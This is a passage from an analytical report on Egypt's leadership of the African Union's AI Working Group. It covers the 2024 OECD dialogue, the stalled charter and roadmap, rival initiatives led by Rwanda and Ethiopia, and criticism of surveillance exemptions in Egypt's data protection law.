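The strategy gave the Working Group no further tasks, but Egypt kept the group active for at least a few more months. From 19 to 21 November 2024 it hosted the group's members for a dialogue with the OECD on how to carry out the strategy. Experts from Africa and European universities and staff from the British, Italian and American embassies also attended. Daily News Egypt reported that more than 20 countries and international organisations took part, some of them from outside Africa. The number of African governments may therefore have been well below the roughly 20 members of the coalition that Talaat described at the closing session.

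### The proposed charter and roadmap

At the dialogue, the OECD presented good practice in implementing such a strategy. Participants discussed using AI in government services, health care, education and farming, and how to pay for it. They also discussed two future documents, a roadmap for the strategy and an African AI charter. Daily News Egypt also calls the charter an "ethics charter", which suggests a statement of principles more than a treaty that governments would have to ratify. The British and American representatives said they supported regional talks on the strategy, but the newspaper mentions no offer of money.

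Neither document seems to have been adopted. The idea of a charter came up again four months later in the AU's Peace and Security Council, which has 15 member states and deals with conflicts. Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing from a research organisation in Addis Ababa, records that the Council called in March 2025 for an African Charter on AI and a Common African Position. Egypt was a member at the time, and its two-year term ended in March 2026, according to *Egypt's PSC legacy*, a statement by Eldandarawy, Egypt's ambassador to the AU. Egyptian diplomats could have carried the idea from one body to the other, but the briefing does not name the state that proposed it, and a charter is a fairly obvious thing for an AU body to call for.

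A year later the Council had not got much further. At a session in April 2026 it called for the "progressive development" of AI frameworks "or charters", according to *From Optimism to AI Realism* (Dersso and Habu, 2026). That wording would be odd if a draft charter were nearly ready. There is even less sign of the roadmap, though its contents may have gone into the AU Commission's own plans.

No meeting of the Working Group after November 2024 has been found, though its experts may be working by correspondence. If they are not, the chair has very little to lead. The OECD's profile of Amr Farouk Safwat was still online in January 2026 and named him as the current chair. The profile is undated and could be out of date, but nobody seems to have announced a successor, so Egypt probably still holds the post in December 2026.

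### Progress against the first phase

The first phase of the strategy ends this month, and the AU has completed few of the items due by then. An AU statement, which the EU-Africa Chamber republished as *African Union Champions Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Africa's Socioeconomic Transformation*, describes the Union as already supporting governments "through its five-year Implementation Plan". The plan does not appear to be public. Because the strategy left most responsibilities to be assigned in the plan, outsiders cannot tell which body is behind schedule.

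The AU does not appear to have set up the Advisory Board, the Ethics Board or the regional fund for responsible AI. In May 2025 Lerato Mataboge, who succeeded Abou-Zeid as commissioner for infrastructure and energy, named four obstacles to AI in Africa. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Africa's Prosperity and Collaboration*, a page from the AU's infrastructure programme, AU-PIDA, lists them as the funding gap, digital infrastructure, skills and a lack of good datasets. The strategy had identified much the same problems the year before. Governments have done more about national strategies, the main thing the AU asked of them. By 2026 more than a dozen member states had adopted one, though most had not.

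The AU has made more progress on peace and security. The strategy called for an expert group on this subject, and the AU established one in March 2025. According to an African Union statement from that month, the Peace and Security Council had requested the group before the strategy was adopted, at a session Uganda chaired in June 2024, a month before the Executive Council met in Accra. Egypt contributed to that session through the head of a Cairo centre for conflict resolution and peacebuilding, who spoke by video link, allAfrica reported. The centre was then co-chairing a network of African research centres on peace.

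The African Union's *AU Advisory Group on AI* sets out the new group's terms. The group brings together regional representatives, AU departments, UN bodies and think tanks, and its tasks include advice on military AI, misinformation and early warning of conflicts. It has a secretariat, a renewable four-year term and a duty to report every six months. The ministers gave Egypt's Working Group none of these in 2019. The AU does not name the regional representatives' countries, so its description cannot confirm that Egypt holds North Africa's seat. Samson Itodo, a Nigerian, chairs the group.

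The Advisory Group's work also overlaps with the Working Group's. Amani Africa reports that the Advisory Group discussed a Common African Position on AI when it met in Nairobi in December 2025. A common stance was also the first task ministers set for the Working Group at Sharm El Sheikh. The new position is supposed to concentrate on governance, peace and security, so the two texts need not be identical, but governance is a large part of any position on AI. The new position was still unfinished in April 2026.

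Dersso and Habu warn that separate initiatives in different parts of the AU could produce a fragmented policy. They want one framework for the whole Union, based on its existing law on human rights, data protection and cybersecurity. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) describes similar overlaps among UNESCO, the OECD and the ITU, which let governments and companies pick whichever forum suits them. Research ICT Africa expects African states to keep negotiating individually with larger powers unless they accept a binding arrangement with the Continental AI Strategy as its baseline. On this view, the strategy has not yet given Africa the single voice that Radwan promised in 2019.

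### The meetings Egypt was due to host

Egypt had a chance to raise AI at a high level in 2026. In February the AU Assembly, the summit of heads of state and government, chose Egypt to host both the Executive Council's June session and the mid-year meeting between the AU and Africa's regional economic communities. Egypt then asked for a postponement, for which the African Union's *Decision on the Postponement of the 49th Ordinary Session* (2026) gives no reason. The Assembly moved the Council's session to Addis Ababa, on 28 and 29 July, and left the mid-year meeting in El Alamein, on Egypt's Mediterranean coast, on 4 October.

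AI does not seem to have featured much at either meeting. The African Union's (2026) long list of matters the Council considered in July includes budgets, water, medicines and treaty ratification, but not AI. Xinhua's *African leaders urge joint action, self-reliance at gatherings in Egypt* (2026) reports that Sisi spoke in El Alamein about self-reliance, sovereignty and the management of shared rivers. Xinhua filed the story on the day of the meeting and may have left out smaller decisions. Hosting the Council would not have put Egypt in charge of its agenda either, since Burundi's foreign minister chaired the session. Still, Egypt could have used the occasion to press the AU on AI, and there is no sign that it did.

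### What Egypt's standing rests on

Egypt set up its National Council for Artificial Intelligence in 2019, the year it proposed the Working Group. The council could coordinate AI policy across ministries, which probably made Egypt's offer to lead other governments more convincing. Egypt's 2021 AI strategy was also early by African standards, but by 2024 several other African countries had strategies too, so having one no longer set Egypt apart as clearly.

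The second Egyptian strategy covers 2025 to 2030, the same years as the AU's planned actions. Cairo Governorate's *Egypt advances AI strategy, digital governance* reports that Raafat Hindi, Talaat's successor as communications minister, announced that the government had approved an executive plan for the strategy, with 56 sub-indicators to measure progress. This is roughly what the AU means by domestication. It makes Egypt one of the more diligent members and gives its officials practical experience to share, but carrying out a continental policy at home is different from leading it.

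Egypt's message has not always been consistent. In September 2026 its planning minister announced "intensive cooperation" with the OECD to formulate a national AI strategy, but the country already had one, as Whitehead (2026) points out in *Egypt Begins OECD Work on a National AI Strategy*. The minister may have meant an update or a plan for particular sectors. Another government that wanted to copy Egypt's strategy would have trouble telling which document to use.

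Egypt has also written a charter for responsible AI and, more recently, detailed guidelines. The OECD's policy catalogue describes two sets of guidelines on a page headed *African Working Group on AI*. One set is for generative AI and covers risks, ethical safeguards and advice for particular sectors. The other is for trustworthy and responsible AI. If the AU started drafting its own charter, Egyptian officials could offer text that their government had already approved. There is no evidence that the AU has used Egyptian text in this way.

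The OECD connection has probably done more for Egypt within the AU. Egypt adheres to the non-binding OECD AI Principles, and its communications ministry worked with the OECD on the November 2024 dialogue. Egypt could therefore bring outside expertise to the Working Group, which had no budget of its own. But critics already think the continental strategy borrows too much from Western organisations, and a closer link with the OECD is unlikely to change their minds.

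Egypt has a clearer mandate in the Arab League than in the AU, where no vote for the Working Group's chair is on record. Telecompaper's *Egypt to head regional AI governance and quantum computing groups* reports that Arab telecommunications ministers created a permanent committee on AI and emerging technologies in January 2026 to develop a common regional stance. At a meeting in Tunisia on 31 July, Egypt was elected to chair the committee's working groups on AI governance and quantum computing. Egypt Independent's *Egypt wins chairmanship of AI governance, quantum computing working groups* (2026), a story from Egypt's state news agency, presents this as a sign of Arab trust in the country. Ten AU members also belong to the Arab League, so the posts could help Egypt build support for a shared position, although the other 45 AU members had no part in the election.

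Egypt also uses these credentials outside Africa. On 9 November 2026, foreign minister Badr Abdelatty addressed a session on AI governance at a G7 ministerial meeting in Paris. He presented the national council, the national strategy and a national governance framework adopted for 2026, as Ahmed Kahil (2026) reported in the Egyptian newspaper *Veto*. The invitation reflects Egypt's general diplomatic weight at least as much as its work in the AU.

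### Rwanda, Smart Africa and Ethiopia

Other African governments have also been active on AI. In April 2025 Rwanda hosted the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali, which produced an Africa Declaration on AI and a plan for a $60 billion Africa AI Fund. The $60 billion is a target, and is 600 times the size of the fund AUDA-NEPAD had proposed a year earlier. Smart Africa, an alliance headquartered in Kigali, also initiated a new Africa AI Council. Through Smart Africa, Rwanda can pursue a continental policy without waiting for the AU's communications ministers to meet.

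Safwat represents Egypt on Smart Africa's steering committee, according to his OECD profile. Whitehead's *Rwanda and Egypt to draft AI cooperation agreement after Cairo talks* (2026) reports that Hindi met Rwanda's technology minister, Paula Ingabire, in Cairo on 29 June 2026, and that the two countries are to draft an agreement on AI cooperation. The talks suggest that the two governments see more to gain from working together than from competing for the title of leader. However, a bilateral agreement would not by itself revive the Working Group.

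Ethiopia presents a more direct challenge. In May 2025 Addis Ababa hosted a dialogue on AI that drew more than 40 countries, about twice the number Egypt had reported for its own event. The turnout is limited evidence of Ethiopia's standing, because the AU has its headquarters in the city and diplomats can easily attend meetings there. Also in Addis Ababa, Mataboge warned about inequality, pointing out that four countries, Egypt among them, had received over 83% of African AI start-up funding in the first quarter of 2025. Egypt's success as a market may therefore complicate its claim to speak for the continent.

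Amani Africa reports that in February 2026 the AU Assembly endorsed Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, as AU Champion for AI. A champion is a political advocate and does not run a policy, but Abiy has stronger backing than Egypt, because the Assembly is the AU's highest body and Egypt chairs a group of experts that a ministers' committee requested. South Africa also has a claim to leadership, since the same summit decided to hold an annual AI for Africa conference and the first took place in Cape Town in September 2025.

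Ethiopia soon made use of its position. Its foreign minister, Gedion Timothewos, chaired the Peace and Security Council's session on AI in April, a month after Egypt had left the Council. The head of Ethiopia's AI institute and Itodo were on the programme to give briefings, and the Council planned to visit the institute the next day. Gedion cited Abiy's title as evidence of political momentum and urged Africa to build on the continental strategy, according to ENA's *Ethiopia Leads AU Push to Harness AI for Peace*. ENA is Ethiopia's state news agency, and its headline favours its own government as much as Egyptian coverage favours Egypt's.

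Relations between Egypt and Ethiopia are bad. Xinhua reported that by October 2026 each had expelled a diplomat from the other's embassy, and the AU was calling for "maximum restraint". No source links the quarrel to AI policy. But an Ethiopian champion and an Egyptian chair would need to cooperate fairly closely to get much done, and that looks unlikely at present.

### Egypt's record at home

Egypt's government describes its domestic policy as a complete national system for governing AI in the public interest. Daily News Egypt reported that OECD policy analyst Lucia Russo, speaking at the November 2024 dialogue, acknowledged Egypt's progress under its national strategy, including its work on training and its regional leadership. Russo was the ministry's guest, so some of her praise was courtesy.

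Digital rights groups inside and outside Egypt are more worried about surveillance. Critics object to two provisions of Egypt's 2020 data protection law. One exempts personal data held by national security bodies, and the other gives the defence ministry, the interior ministry and the intelligence service seats on the data protection regulator's board. The AU tells governments to begin regulating AI by applying their data protection laws, but Egypt's does not cover the agencies whose use of AI could most harm political opponents.

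Hanne Juncher, a director at the Council of Europe, which works on human rights and democracy in 46 states, told the dialogue Egypt hosted that AI can become "a tool of political repression" (*OECD-African Union (AU) Artificial Intelligence (AI) Dialogue*, 2024). She was speaking generally while introducing the Council's approach, and it would be wrong to read her remark as a comment on Egypt.

So far the criticism does not seem to have damaged Egypt's standing with other governments. Arab states elected it to chair their group on AI governance in 2026, and the OECD is still working with it. Governments choose the chairs of these groups, and many would not want a stricter surveillance law themselves. Egypt's record would matter more if the AU began to negotiate a charter with substantive provisions on rights. Dersso and Habu want the Peace and Security Council to deal with biometric surveillance,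 the misuse of facial recognition and "digital authoritarian tools". In those negotiations, Egypt, as chair of the Working Group, would have to support limits that its own law does not place on its security services, or argue for leaving them out.
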